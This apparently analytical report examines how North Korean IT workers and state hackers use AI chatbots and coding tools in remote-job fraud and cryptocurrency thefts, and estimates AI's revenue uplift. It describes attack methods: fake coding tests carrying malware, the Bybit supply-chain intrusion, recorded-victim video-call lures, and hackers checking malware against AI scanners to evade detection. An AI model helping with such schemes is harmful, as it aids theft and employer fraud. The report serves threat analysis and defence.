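Once the company makes an offer, someone has to receive the laptop and pass the checks. At this stage, the workers use AI mostly to organise other people. OpenAI found them using ChatGPT to write text for recruiting Americans to receive laptops, to research remote-working set-ups, and to help write small programs that stop a computer from going to sleep. Physical checks still end some placements. Flare found a manager's note saying that a job at a major telecommunications company would end that week because of a fingerprint check.

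OpenAI saw two kinds of user. The "core operators" used ChatGPT to automate résumés, research the technical set-up and write adverts for contractors around the world. The others, probably those contractors, used it to complete application tasks and to write messages asking the core operators about pay and which fake persona to use. Some of this second group seemed to be in Africa, posing as applicants. At least some teams therefore use AI to help manage a paid workforce.

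Anthropic's study is the most detailed look at what happens after hiring. The company began with accounts that public reporting had linked to the scheme, found more through private exchanges of information with other firms, and sorted what the users did with Claude:

| Activity | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Frontend development | 61% | Building the parts of a website or app that users see |
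| Programming and scripting | 26% | Python scripts, general coding tasks |
| Interview preparation | 10% | Mock interviews, practice answers |
| Backend development | 3% | Server programs and the connections between systems |

About 80% of the use looked like the work of someone who already had a job. Programming makes up 90% of the use in the table, so the 80% must exclude some of it, perhaps code for recruitment tests or sample projects. Anthropic doesn't explain how it decided which use to include in the 80%. It also doesn't say whether the percentages count messages, conversations or accounts, and it describes the number of accounts only as "a large number".

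If the figure is roughly right, the workers used Claude far more for keeping jobs than for winning them. That makes sense, since an interview lasts an hour and even a short job lasts weeks. It also means that most of what Anthropic saw was ordinary software development that wouldn't look criminal on its own.

Anthropic goes much further, saying that the operators don't appear able to write code, fix errors or communicate professionally in English without Claude. It says they need step-by-step guidance to build basic parts of a web page and ask Claude to explain workplace customs. In its simulated examples, one user asks what a smiling emoticon means and another asks how to use Outlook. Anthropic says these people still pass technical interviews, hold jobs at Fortune 500 companies and satisfy their employers. It takes the Fortune 500 detail from public reporting, and it could not observe the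 employers' side itself.

Microsoft's and Recorded Future's accounts are consistent with heavy AI use, but they describe help from both software and people. Microsoft reports that Jasper Sleet workers use AI to translate messages and documents, answer colleagues' technical questions, write code snippets and keep the same tone across email and chat. In Recorded Future's material, workers built custom versions of ChatGPT for particular jobs but also relied on one another. During one team meeting, a worker was chatting on Telegram with a colleague, who said it was his birthday and advised the worker to pick an easy task while he was away.

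AI also makes it easier to hold several jobs at once. *North Korean IT worker infiltrations exploded 220% over the past 12 months* (Gerut, 2025) reports that CrowdStrike found workers using chatbots to answer Slack messages and draft emails, partly so that they could keep more than one job. Recorded Future watched one worker keep up a Slack account as "Patrick" at an AI company while interviewing elsewhere as "Michael Brown". But chatbots did not prevent scheduling conflicts. The workers tended to put new interviews ahead of existing meetings, and managers complained about unexplained absences. One manager praised a worker's coding but, in the same conversation, criticised a last-minute absence and poor communication.

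Some workers don't do the job themselves. Nisos found three arrangements in the cell it studied. In one, the operative attends the meetings and does the work. In another, an American is the face of the job while the operative works behind the scenes, and the two probably split the pay equally. In the third, the operative attends the meetings and passes the work to an outsider, whom the cell calls a "bidder". Asia Business Daily's *Using AI to Answer Interview Questions and Alter Faces* (2026) describes a Wall Street Journal documentary in which an Ohio man admits attending company meetings in person and sharing a job worth $75,000.

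AI helps operatives least with collecting their pay. Recorded Future found workers using Google Translate to prepare excuses for using a personal bank account, and trying to steer employers towards their preferred payment services.

### What the counts can and can't show

News reports most often cite CrowdStrike's figures as a sign of AI's effect. The company found that the workers had infiltrated more than 320 companies in the 12 months before its August 2025 report, up 220% from the year before, which implies an earlier total of about 100. Gerut attributes most of the workers' success to automating the steps of getting and keeping a job. The growth seems to have continued, since CrowdStrike (2026) reported that Famous Chollima's activity more than doubled in 2025.

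The 320 companies are only the ones CrowdStrike knows about, and the true total must be higher. Christina Chapman's network alone reached nearly as many over about three years, and the cell that Nisos studied won 76 offers in nine months. Some of the growth may come from better detection, because the 12 months began soon after prosecutors unsealed the Chapman indictment, when employers had new reason to check their remote staff. CrowdStrike also told Gerut that the workers were moving into Europe, with new laptop farms serving jobs in Romania and Poland, and a new market would raise the count with or without AI. The workers very probably did get into more companies, but CrowdStrike has no group of workers without AI to compare them with, so its count can't show how much of the increase AI caused.

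AI companies' evidence has a different limit, because each company sees only its own users. The workers Recorded Future watched used ChatGPT, Grammarly and Google Translate, and a worker might easily write résumés with one company's chatbot and code with another's. Anthropic's split may therefore reflect what people like to use Claude for as much as what the scheme uses AI for. If workers ran models on their own machines, no provider would see it. cyberwarrior76's *The Offline Turn* reports that the Korean security firm Genians found Kimsuky, a North Korean espionage group, running language models on its own servers in 2026. No other firm has confirmed the finding, and it doesn't concern IT workers.

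Attribution is also uncertain. OpenAI says it could not determine the users' locations or nationalities, and linked them to North Korea because they behaved like workers in known cases. That method can miss workers who have changed their habits, and might also sweep in other people who fake their way into remote jobs. Recorded Future has firmer clues. Parts of two passwords look like random letters but spell "my mother" and the name of a mythical horse when typed on a Korean keyboard, and some workers checked the time in Pyongyang.

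OpenAI says that it "cannot independently assess the success of these operations". It knows what the users asked for but not whether they got the job, while employers seldom know what a worker typed into a chatbot. Recorded Future's videos are especially useful because they show both sides of the conversation, though only for a few clusters. The security firms have some reason to stress the danger because they sell products that screen applicants or detect intruders, and Anthropic and OpenAI have an interest in showing that they catch misuse.

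### Are the workers less skilled than before?

Anthropic's larger argument is that the state could once send out only as many IT workers as its elite universities could train, but that Claude and similar models have removed this limit by letting people who can't code hold engineering jobs. If so, the scheme could grow as fast as the state could find workers.

Some evidence suggests the workers are not especially skilled. Those who read out wrong answers clearly didn't catch the mistakes. The investigator ZachXBT, who examined files from workers' compromised devices, called the workers "in no way sophisticated" but persistent, according to CryptoSlate's *ZachXBT exposes North Korean IT workers operating 30 fake identities*.

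But a prompt doesn't show what someone could have done without help. Many competent programmers now ask chatbots to fix their code, and a good one who had never used Outlook might well ask how it works. Someone whose first language is Korean may need help with a joke about a picnic but not with a database. Anthropic's own examples range from checking whether a programming language is installed to running Kafka, a system for moving large streams of data, on a cluster of servers. These requests could easily come from people with very different abilities, or from one able person working outside their speciality.

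In 2025, Microsoft described the same workforce as "highly skilled" and said that some employers counted these workers among their most talented staff. The Silverstar workers did most of their work before ChatGPT, so they must have been able to do a fair amount without it.

Generative AI probably has not yet produced a new generation of untrained recruits. Training begins at about middle-school age, so nearly all the people Anthropic observed in 2025 must have started it years before ChatGPT came out. The state could have shortened courses after that, or sent out students who would once have failed, but nobody has published evidence of either. If AI changes whom the state recruits, the effect should appear mainly among people who start work in the later 2020s.

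The one well-documented recruit with no technical skills was employable because the cell split the job in two, not because of AI. The researcher Hayden McKenzie got into two of the cell's Slack workspaces and followed the recruit, a young woman known as Jasmine, through her first three weeks. According to McKenzie (2026), in *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations*, Jasmine had never had a job interview, yet within days the cell gave her an invented identity and put her in front of a client's chief executive. The cell had recruited her as a "caller" for her spoken English, while operatives who already had contracts with the same client did the technical work. Sea's team similarly used Hasan to speak for Jack Long.

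A sudden loss of access would be a better test of how much the workers depend on AI. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, and if the workers could not code or write an email without Claude, their work should have collapsed within days. Anthropic doesn't report what happened to their jobs, and a banned worker could have switched to another chatbot the same day.

The evidence suggests that AI is more a convenience for existing workers than a substitute for skill, but it also seems to widen the range of jobs they can take. A programmer trained in one area can accept work in another, and the newest cases go beyond programming. *North Korea-linked IT Workers Are Getting Hired Inside Western Companies* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Huntress confirmed five North Korea-linked hires in 2026 in IT, sales and marketing, and healthcare, and found that such workers often do the job they are paid for.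 A marketing job requires fluent written English more than computer science training, and a chatbot can provide the English.

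## What does AI add to cryptocurrency theft?

Chatbots help North Korea's IT workers with English and unfamiliar software, but the state's best hackers needed that help less. In February 2025 they stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, and investigators' published findings do not mention AI. The theft is therefore a useful baseline for later thefts in which AI is mentioned.

### How hackers robbed Bybit

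Bybit kept the money in a "multisig" wallet, which pays out only when several people sign. The signers used software from a supplier, Safe{Wallet}. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), Safe{Wallet} traced the theft to the laptop of one of its developers, who on 4 February downloaded a project disguised as a stock-investment simulator. The hackers used the laptop to get into the supplier's cloud systems, and worked during the developer's usual hours to avoid notice. On 19 February they planted malicious code in Safe{Wallet}'s website. Two days later the signers approved what looked like a routine transaction, which sent the money to the hackers.

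The Bybit theft did not depend on a flaw in a blockchain program. Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) reports that two weeks before the theft, one of the security firm's staff predicted that any billion-dollar theft in 2025 would come from a lapse in operational security, meaning the way people handle devices and approvals. The firm first guessed that the hackers had broken into several signers' devices, but this did not match what Safe{Wallet} later found.

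Within a week of the theft, the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) blamed TraderTraitor, the group the FBI also blames for the Binance theft. The hackers had wiped their malware and command history from the developer's laptop, so they could have used a chatbot without leaving a record. Still, the theft depended mainly on patience, a convincing approach to that developer and close knowledge of the supplier's software. A team that could carry it out in early 2025 did not obviously need AI for later thefts.

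AI could help such hackers deceive people, write malware or find flaws in blockchain programs. There is direct evidence of the first two, though mostly from thefts much smaller than the one from Bybit.

### HexagonalRodent

The best-documented case of AI use involves a less skilled group. *Inside Lazarus* (Hutchins, 2026) describes HexagonalRodent, a group that the security company Expel is highly confident works for the North Korean state. Its members offer software developers well-paid jobs and send them a coding test with hidden malware, which copies passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from the developer's computer. Expel suspects that the members began as IT workers and later moved into theft.

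Expel's monitoring showed the group using ChatGPT and Cursor, an AI coding tool. When Expel contacted the two companies, OpenAI found a small number of accounts linked to the group, and Cursor blocked the user. The hackers also accidentally exposed some of the prompts they used to generate two new tools, one of them a control panel for recording victims' keystrokes. These prompts are strong evidence that AI helped write the tools. The code was also full of emojis, which programmers rarely type, though that alone would be weak evidence.

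It is less clear how much the group relied on AI. Its main malware, BeaverTail and OtterCookie, is not new, and because the group scrambles the code, Expel could not tell whether AI had helped to write it. Only a small program that loads the malware showed signs of AI. Hutchins calls the group's AI use heavy, while OpenAI describes "limited ChatGPT usage", mostly questions that also have innocent uses, such as how to recover a password or secure a server. OpenAI says its models refused or redirected openly malicious requests, and that it saw no new capabilities. Both descriptions may be accurate, because OpenAI could not see what the group did in Cursor or other tools.

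The group also used AI to create fake employers, much as the IT workers do. It gave these companies full leadership teams, with a LinkedIn account for each executive and often an AI-generated portrait, and registered one company in Mexico. A related site, for a company called AI Health Chains, was built with Anima, an AI web-design service, and its home page showed an AI-generated video of laboratory workers. Expel confirmed that the company's coding tests carried the same malware, but could not confirm that HexagonalRodent ran the site. Hutchins suspects that fake companies catch more people than unsolicited messages do. They take longer to set up, though, and one suspicious applicant can expose the company as fake.

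Expel examined a database that the group had left exposed. It listed 26,584 wallets taken from 2,726 infected computers. The entries carried 31 campaign codes divided among six teams, so the group may have had about 31 operators. Wallets taken in the first three months of 2026 held up to $12 million.

The hackers may have stolen far less than that $12 million. The database recorded addresses and balances but no private keys, and many of the wallets were protected by hardware devices that would probably have kept the hackers out. Expel could trace money from only 13 wallets to an address it knew North Korea controlled. That address has received just over $1.1 million since 2023, possibly including money from other campaigns.

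Hutchins had previously argued that generative AI would not make malware much easier to write, because language models tend to reproduce well-known techniques that security software is good at catching. HexagonalRodent partly changed that view. Most personal computers run no protective software, so unoriginal malware is good enough to rob an individual. It also worked in a few cases where developers opened the test on a work computer. Their employers' security products raised no alarm at first, probably because the malware used programming languages that developers run every day.

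AI seems to have saved the group work on tools and websites, but nobody knows how many of the 2,726 computers it would have infected without AI. Fake job offers and BeaverTail both worked before the group used AI. The group's most ambitious step, in March 2026, was to hide malware in fast-draft, an add-on for code editors. Someone with the same name as the add-on's developer had been infected nine days before the compromise was discovered, so the group may simply have used a stolen password.

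### Familiar faces on a fake call

On 12 November 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized cloud servers behind a scheme called FaceStealer, which stole more than $400 million in cryptocurrency in 18 months. The department called the scheme "Super Intelligence-Enabled", but officials described how it works in less dramatic terms.

*Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) describes how the hackers take over a victim's account on a service such as Telegram or Slack and, sometimes months later, invite the victim's contacts to a video meeting. A target who joins sees several people on screen, one of whom claims that the target's sound isn't working and offers a fix that installs malware. Meanwhile, the hackers record the target's webcam to use against the next set of contacts.

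Most of the people on screen are recordings of earlier victims. The FBI got a warrant to seize more than 900 such videos, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *FBI disrupts intricate North Korean fake-call scheme tied to $400M in crypto*, likewise reports that the hackers used recordings of trusted contacts. They made deepfakes of prominent cryptocurrency figures only "in some instances". A recording of a real colleague takes little work to use and looks convincing because it shows the actual person. It can't answer questions, but the invented sound problem probably helps to hide that. The hackers can also read their victims' old chats and tailor messages to each contact. A language model would make that easier, but Greig does not report any official saying that they used one.

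Earlier in the year, Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, investigated a similar trick at a financial technology company. *UNC1069 Targets Cryptocurrency Sector with New Tooling and AI-Enabled Social Engineering* (Inman and Hernandez, 2026) attributes the intrusion to UNC1069, a group that Mandiant links to North Korea with high confidence. The hackers used a cryptocurrency executive's stolen Telegram account, a fake Zoom meeting and a made-up sound problem. The victim said the call showed what looked like a deepfake of another cryptocurrency company's chief executive.

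Mandiant found no forensic evidence to confirm or rule out the use of AI. FaceStealer raises the possibility that the victim watched a real recording and mistook its oddities for signs of a fake. The evidence that UNC1069 uses AI in general is stronger. Google has reported that the group uses Gemini to write tools and research targets, and the security firm Kaspersky says that an overlapping group altered images with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Even so, Mandiant found an unfinished program among the seven kinds of malware on the victim's computer and took it as a sign that some of the group's programmers lack skill. It also judged that UNC1069 played a smaller part in the 2025 thefts than TraderTraitor.

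### The thefts of April to October 2026

The claim that AI is behind the biggest recent thefts rests mostly on how clever the thefts were. The claim began with two attacks on DeFi services in April 2026, both widely blamed on North Korea.

Drift, a derivatives exchange on the Solana blockchain, lost $285 million on 1 April 2026. The company called it "an attack six months in the making" and linked it, with medium confidence, to a North Korean group, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Drift links $285M crypto heist to months-long N.Korea social engineering campaign*. People posing as staff of a trading firm had begun courting the company in autumn 2025, and some of the deception took place in person, according to the law firm Crowell's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026). The impostors got the people who controlled Drift's security settings to sign hidden authorisations in advance. TRM Labs concluded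 that the critical weakness "was not a smart contract bug", meaning a flaw in a program that runs on a blockchain, The Hacker News (2026) reported. The hackers then used an invented token with a fake trading history as collateral and took real assets in about 12 minutes.

Kelp DAO lost $292 million on 18 April. Its bridge, which moves tokens between blockchains, needed only one verifier to confirm a transfer, and the hackers exploited that design flaw, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026).

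Nick Carlsen, a TRM Labs investigator and former FBI analyst, thinks the hackers very likely used AI to choose these targets and design the attacks. "This is all stuff North Korea never used to do," Carlsen said, according to The Next Web's *AI gave North Korean hackers a $600 million month* (2026). More than half a dozen other researchers pointed to the number of attacks on DeFi services, which reached 28 to 30 in April, almost double the previous record. The original report is Bloomberg Law's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026).

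Carlsen has followed North Korean thefts for years, and a sudden change in a group's habits does need explaining. But the Bybit theft was also sophisticated, and in the Drift theft, AI could have contributed least to the months of meetings with staff. TRM Labs' own report in April was more cautious. According to Claims Journal's *North Koreans Seen as Likely Hackers in Massive Binance Heist* (2026), it described a shift to longer and more complex operations, perhaps aided by AI and other techniques such as meeting targets in person. Kelp DAO is a somewhat better candidate for AI help, because a model that reviews code and settings might well notice a single point of failure, though an experienced hacker might too.

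The number of attacks reached a record in the first half of 2026. Exploits of smart contract code caused most of the increase but took only a small share of the stolen money, according to TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High*. The Drift and Kelp DAO thefts accounted for most of the money. The Defiant's *Crypto Hacks Hit Record 212 Incidents in H1 2026* (2026), which uses a count by the security firm Blockaid, also reports a record number of incidents, with lower losses than a year earlier. AI may well have caused a surge in small thefts by criminals in many countries while contributing little to the two large ones.

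In September, five weeks before the Binance theft, the exchange Bitget lost $387 million. Donnelly (2026), in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*, attributes both thefts to North Korea and says they used the same method. Bitget's loss matches the sum in Euronews' *North Korean hackers suspected in €332.8m crypto heist* (2026). The repeated method suggests the hackers had found a weakness they could reuse. AI might have helped them find it, but they would hardly have needed AI to repeat a method that had just worked.

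In EconoTimes' *AI Helps North Korean Hackers Target High-Value Crypto Firms* (2026), Carlsen says TraderTraitor's recent techniques point to extensive AI use, and Park Seong-su of the security firm Zscaler says AI can reduce the expertise and time such operations need. Other experts believe the hackers use AI mainly to research targets and write tailored messages. These uses are plausible for a group that may have only about a dozen members, but the group that robbed Bybit was also a small team of specialists.

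AI has one documented role in the Binance theft, as bait. The engineer infected in June had been trying to install an AI coding tool. Binance's investigators blamed the malicious download, not faulty code written by AI, so *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) overstates AI's role when it attributes the theft to "vibe coding", which means writing software by telling an AI what you want. The hackers who robbed Bybit had used a fake stock simulator as bait. The popularity of AI tools gives them a new disguise that many engineers will want to install.

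In general, the evidence of AI use is weakest for the largest thefts:

| Theft or campaign | Date | Amount | Evidence that the hackers used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| HexagonalRodent | January to March 2026 | unknown; wallets held up to $12 million | Leaked prompts, and accounts found by OpenAI and Cursor |
| FaceStealer | 18 months to November 2026 | over $400 million | US officials report deepfakes in some cases |
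| Drift | April 2026 | $285 million | Analysts' inference |
| Kelp DAO | April 2026 | $292 million | Analysts' inference |
| Binance | October 2026 | about $6.4 billion | Analysts' inference |
| Bybit | February 2025 | about $1.5 billion | None in investigators' findings |

This pattern may partly reflect which groups leave evidence behind. HexagonalRodent left its prompts and a database where outsiders could find them, while the hackers who robbed Bybit and Binance destroyed many of their traces. TraderTraitor could be using AI every day without outsiders being able to prove it.

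### Can AI find flaws in blockchain programs?

Researchers can measure this kind of help by giving an AI agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps by itself) a flawed program and seeing whether it works out how to take the money. The best-known study, published by Anthropic in December 2025, found that AI agents could have carried out more than half of that year's blockchain exploits on their own, according to The Next Web. Scanning a smart contract for flaws cost an average of $1.22. The study also estimated that "potential exploit revenue", the money that agents' attacks could have brought in, was doubling every 1.3 months.

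At $1.22 each, scanning 100,000 contracts would cost $122,000, a trivial sum for hackers who steal hundreds of millions. The revenue figure is harder to apply to real thefts. A total that doubles every 1.3 months grows about 600-fold in a year, and actual losses to code exploits grew nowhere near that fast in the first half of 2026. One likely reason is that the study's headline result concerns contracts that thieves had already robbed, so each was known to have a flaw and money in it. A thief scanning live contracts has to search through many that are sound or nearly empty, and has to find the vulnerable ones before other thieves running the same search.

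Two other tests gave nearly opposite results on whether AI is better at finding flaws or exploiting them. Engineers at a16z, a venture capital firm, tested an AI trained on past DeFi hacks. It "always found the vulnerability" but still needed a person's help to design a fully profitable attack. On EVMbench, a benchmark of AI on smart contracts, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 72.2% of tasks when asked to exploit flaws but only about half as often when asked to detect them, according to Binance's research arm in April 2026.

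The a16z result may look better on detection because its AI had studied earlier hacks, which tend to repeat the same few mistakes. A model also gets clear feedback when it tries to exploit a flaw, because the money either moves or it doesn't, but it gets no feedback when it misses a flaw during a search. AI companies have released much stronger models since April, so both results probably understate what a thief could do with a commercial model at the end of 2026. The Next Web says there is no evidence that the April hackers had access to Mythos, a powerful hacking model that Anthropic had kept from general release.

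Security companies say AI is already transforming cryptocurrency theft. Aneirin Flynn, who runs the audit firm Failsafe, says that hackers once took months to find a weakness in a blockchain service and now take days or even hours. Flynn's firm sells protection against such attacks, but the measured costs are consistent with this claim.

Even an AI that could find every flaw in smart contracts would not explain most of the money North Korea is known to have stolen. TRM Labs traces most of it to a few break-ins at companies' systems. Five of these break-ins, including those at Binance, Bybit and Bitget, account for $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion that North Korea has stolen since 2017. The hackers had to get at the people and machines that approve payments, and the smart contract tests did not measure whether AI can do that.

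### AI on the victims' side

Several of HexagonalRodent's targets also used AI, asking a chatbot to check the coding test before they ran it. Leading models often found the hidden malware easily. Some of these developers then publicly exposed the fake recruiters, which ruined several campaigns. The hackers responded by asking American AI models to look for malware in their own tests, presumably so they could keep changing the code until a model missed it.

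The developer has an advantage here, since a check costs almost nothing and the hackers can't know which model the developer will use. That only helps developers who check, and the owners of 2,726 infected computers evidently did not, or used a tool that missed the malware. Developers can also scan a smart contract before publishing it, for the same small sum that a thief would pay to scan it afterwards. Binance's researchers cite a survey in which over 80% of developers used AI to build software but fewer than 40% used it for advanced testing.

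Exchanges also use AI for defense, with mixed results. The OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026) reports that Binance used more than 100 AI models to block $10.53 billion in "risky funds" between early 2025 and early 2026. Bybit had an AI system monitoring for unusual withdrawals when it lost $1.5 billion, according to *Communications of the ACM*.

We can learn little from either failure about how well AI spots ordinary scams. Bybit's own staff had approved the transfer there, and Binance's own systems had signed the one at Binance. A program trained to notice suspicious customers is poorly suited to stopping a payment that has every approval it needs. But the money left Binance faster than staff could reasonably have investigated, so an automated check that could hold a payment despite valid signatures would have been one of the few ways to stop it.

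## How much extra revenue does AI bring in?

North Korea's IT workers earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year and its hackers have stolen billions, but there is no public estimate of how much of that money comes from using AI. The totals are rough, and one or two huge thefts can greatly change a year's figure. A simple model of the IT worker scheme gives a better idea of how much AI could add and what would limit the gain.

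### What counts as uplift

Uplift is the difference between what an actor achieves with AI and what the same actor would have achieved without it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) similarly defines it as the extra harm AI makes possible, and looks for evidence of it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Some of the hackers it describes broke into a company within two or three hours, and single operators attacked dozens of victims at once.

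Faster attacks at larger scale don't bring in proportionally more money. Anthropic argues that autonomous AI reduces the skill and labour an attack needs while "leaving potential payoffs largely unchanged". An exchange's wallet holds the same sum whether a thief takes six months or six days to reach it. Attackers gain by attempting more attacks, including on targets that were once too small to be worth the effort. People still choose the targets and convert what they steal into cash, and in several of the most serious break-ins a person directed every step. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they are a poor guide to the average criminal.

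The size of the uplift also depends on what "without AI" means. Amazon's safety framework counts only the help a model gives beyond "other publicly available research or tools", according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). By that definition, a worker who loses Claude and switches to ChatGPT has lost almost nothing, even if chatbots in general have doubled the worker's income. This section instead compares revenue with what it would be in a world without generative AI, where teams could still hire more English speakers and copy more code from the internet, as they did before 2022.

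Thieves can also use someone else's AI. Anthropic found criminals running attacks with access keys stolen from its customers. Binance says the October hackers used an internal AI tool, presumably Binance's own, according to The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026).

### How much the IT workers earn

The $800 million a year that Holland & Knight cites is the top of a range. *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the workers' 2024 earnings at $350 million to $800 million. In March 2026 Flare, summarising its work with IBM X-Force, gave a figure of about $500 million a year without explaining where it came from.

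Estimates of the workforce differ far more. UN experts have put it at a few thousand people. Flare estimates 3,000 to 10,000, and adds that some reports cite more than 100,000 workers in 40 countries. The table divides each revenue figure by three possible workforce sizes.

| Revenue a year | Per head, 4,000 workers | Per head, 10,000 workers | Per head, 100,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $350 million | $87,500 | $35,000 | $3,500 |
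| $500 million | $125,000 | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| $800 million | $200,000 | $80,000 | $8,000 |

The last column can't be right for programmers, because $8,000 a year is less than one month's quota at Silverstar. The 100,000 probably includes labourers of all kinds. Flare describes workers "across multiple industries", and the spread of countries fits the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), which covers overseas labour in general. The team sent advance notice of its findings to 35 countries.

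An average of $200,000 per worker looks too high. Flare says a single worker can earn more than $300,000 a year, but that figure describes a top earner. At the Silverstar workers' average of about $113,000, earning $350 million to $800 million would take between 3,100 and 7,100 workers, roughly in line with the smaller workforce estimates.

Investigators have traced only a small part of this money. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) reports that the US Treasury accuses two Russians of laundering about $3.5 million each, one since 2024 and the other since January 2025. The head of a North Korean delegation in Russia, whose job includes ensuring workers meet their earnings targets, sent home at least $500,000. Moving the annual total would take hundreds of launderers working at that pace, unless much of it travels by routes that nobody has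 described.

Estimates of total revenue do not show a jump when the workers took up AI. CrowdStrike's count of infiltrated companies more than tripled in the year to mid-2025. If revenue had grown as fast, it would have passed $1 billion, double Flare's later figure, even starting from the lowest estimate for 2024. But Flare may have been repeating an older estimate, and CrowdStrike counts every infiltrated company equally, even one that employs a worker for only a fortnight and so adds very little revenue.

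### How much the thefts bring in

Blockchains are public, so analysts can measure thefts much better than wages. Chainalysis counted $2.02 billion in thefts by North Korea in 2025, 51% more than in 2024 and a record at the time. That was about 59% of all cryptocurrency stolen worldwide that year (Garcia, 2025, *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again*).

The Bybit theft accounted for roughly $1.46 billion of the $2.02 billion North Korea stole in 2025. Without it, the 2025 total is about $0.56 billion, far less than in 2024. For a fair comparison, the table excludes the largest theft from each year.

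| Year | Total stolen | Largest theft | Total without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $1.34 billion | DMM Bitcoin, about $0.3 billion | about $1.0 billion |
| 2025 | $2.02 billion | Bybit, about $1.46 billion | about $0.56 billion |
| 2026, to 30 October | $7.4 billion | Binance, $6.36 billion | about $1.0 billion |

The first two totals are from Chainalysis and the third is from TRM Labs, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, the last column shows no steady rise over the years in which AI tools improved most. The 2026 figure also depends heavily on a few cases. North Korea stole $643 million in the first half of the year, according to Money.pl's *Korea Północna poluje na krypto. Skradziono setki milionów* (2026), which cites TRM Labs, and about $577 million of that came from the Drift and Kelp DAO thefts.

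After the Binance theft, *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (Lee, 2026) cited Chainalysis figures showing that suspected North Korean attacks caused nearly 89% of reported losses in 2026, up from 15% in 2021. Chainalysis also reported that the average loss per attack rose from $50.65 million to $185.65 million. That near-quadrupling could easily be mistaken for evidence that AI has made the hackers much better.

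The answer depends on whether the average includes the Binance theft, which happened on the day the count ended. 蕃新聞's *北韓駭客占今年加密駭案損失近89%* (2026) notes that the coverage does not specify this, but the average almost certainly does include it. Chainalysis now puts suspected North Korean thefts since 2021 at $13.24 billion. At the end of 2025, its total for the past decade was about $6.7 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea Steals Over $2bn in Crypto in 2025* (2025). Thefts in 2026 must therefore come to at least $6.5 billion, which is impossible without Binance.

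Dividing TRM Labs' $7.4 billion by the average gives about 40 attacks. Without the Binance theft, the other 39 average about $27 million each, roughly half the 2021 figure. This calculation is rough because the two firms count attacks differently, but it suggests that the Binance theft produced the whole increase.

Huge thefts are also too rare to reveal the effect of AI. Suppose that hackers without AI manage a billion-dollar theft once every two years, and that AI doubles the rate to once a year. If such thefts happen at random, the chance of two or more in two years, as in 2025 and 2026, is about 59% with AI and 26% without it. That makes the outcome a little over twice as likely with AI, but better training, or exchanges that hold more money, could raise the chance just as much.

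The sums at stake are still very large for North Korea. Lee reports that the Binance theft equals 22% of the country's gross domestic product in 2025. Adam Farrar, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, told Lee that Pyongyang could keep billions even if investigators recovered half. Even if AI raised the odds of such a theft only slightly, that increase could be worth more than everything AI adds to wages.

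### A worked example

Wages come from thousands of small jobs, so they are easier to model. The money the scheme earns in a year, after outsiders have taken their cut, is:

Net revenue = workers × jobs each × yearly pay × share of the year employed × share kept

The inputs below are illustrative round numbers, but published cases suggest they are about the right size. A job paying $100,000 a year brings in $50,000 if the worker is employed for half the year, which is close to the average per company in the Chapman and Wang cases. The share kept is 0.7. According to the cryptocurrency news outlet DL News, people who lend an identity or account get 20% of the earnings, and launderers take a further cut.

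With 1,000 workers holding one job each, the scheme nets 1,000 × $100,000 × 0.5 × 0.7 = $35 million a year, or $35,000 per job. If chatbots let every worker hold two jobs, revenue doubles to $70 million, an uplift of $35 million.

Each job also needs an identity that will pass the employer's checks. If the teams have only 1,200 usable identities, and each can support one job at a time, they can fill only 1,200 jobs, even if the workers could do more. Revenue is then $42 million and the uplift is $7 million, a fifth of what the workers' extra capacity could have earned.

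How much extra revenue AI brings in depends on which input is scarcest. As long as workers are in short supply, anything that lets them do more, including a chatbot, adds $35,000 for each extra job. Once identities run out, enabling each worker to handle a third or fourth job adds nothing, but one more identity is worth $35,000 a year. The same applies when the scarce input is people to host laptops or speak on camera.

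Facilitators willing to receive a laptop, take a drug test and risk prison are harder to find than names and documents, and will probably run out first. Teams pay brokers only $20 to $200 for an identity package that can earn $35,000 a year. If AI lets the workers take on more jobs, facilitators can ask for more money. If the share kept falls from 0.7 to 0.6, the 1,200 jobs bring in $36 million, and nearly all of the uplift goes to the facilitators.

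AI could ease the shortage of identities by inventing new ones, which freelance clients often accept. Suppose AI supplies the missing 800 identities, but they work only for freelance jobs paying $40,000 a year each. They would add $11.2 million, for a total of $53.2 million. AI can also let more people use one stolen identity, but it helps much less with salaried jobs in the United States, which still depend on real people's details.

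AI could also help workers keep the jobs they have. If each of the 1,000 workers holds one job but stays employed for 60% of the year instead of half, revenue rises to $42 million, the same as with 200 extra jobs, and no new identities are needed. This may matter most, since the workers seem to use Claude mostly after they are hired.

| Scenario (illustrative) | Jobs | Share of the year employed | Share kept | Net revenue | Uplift |
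|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, one job each | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.7 | $35 million | none |
| Two jobs each, plenty of identities | 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.7 | $70 million | $35 million |
| Two jobs each, 1,200 identities | 1,200 | 0.5 | 0.7 | $42 million | $7 million |
| The same, with dearer facilitators | 1,200 | 0.5 | 0.6 | $36 million | $1 million |
| 1,200 salaried jobs and 800 freelance | 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.7 | $53.2 million | $18.2 million |
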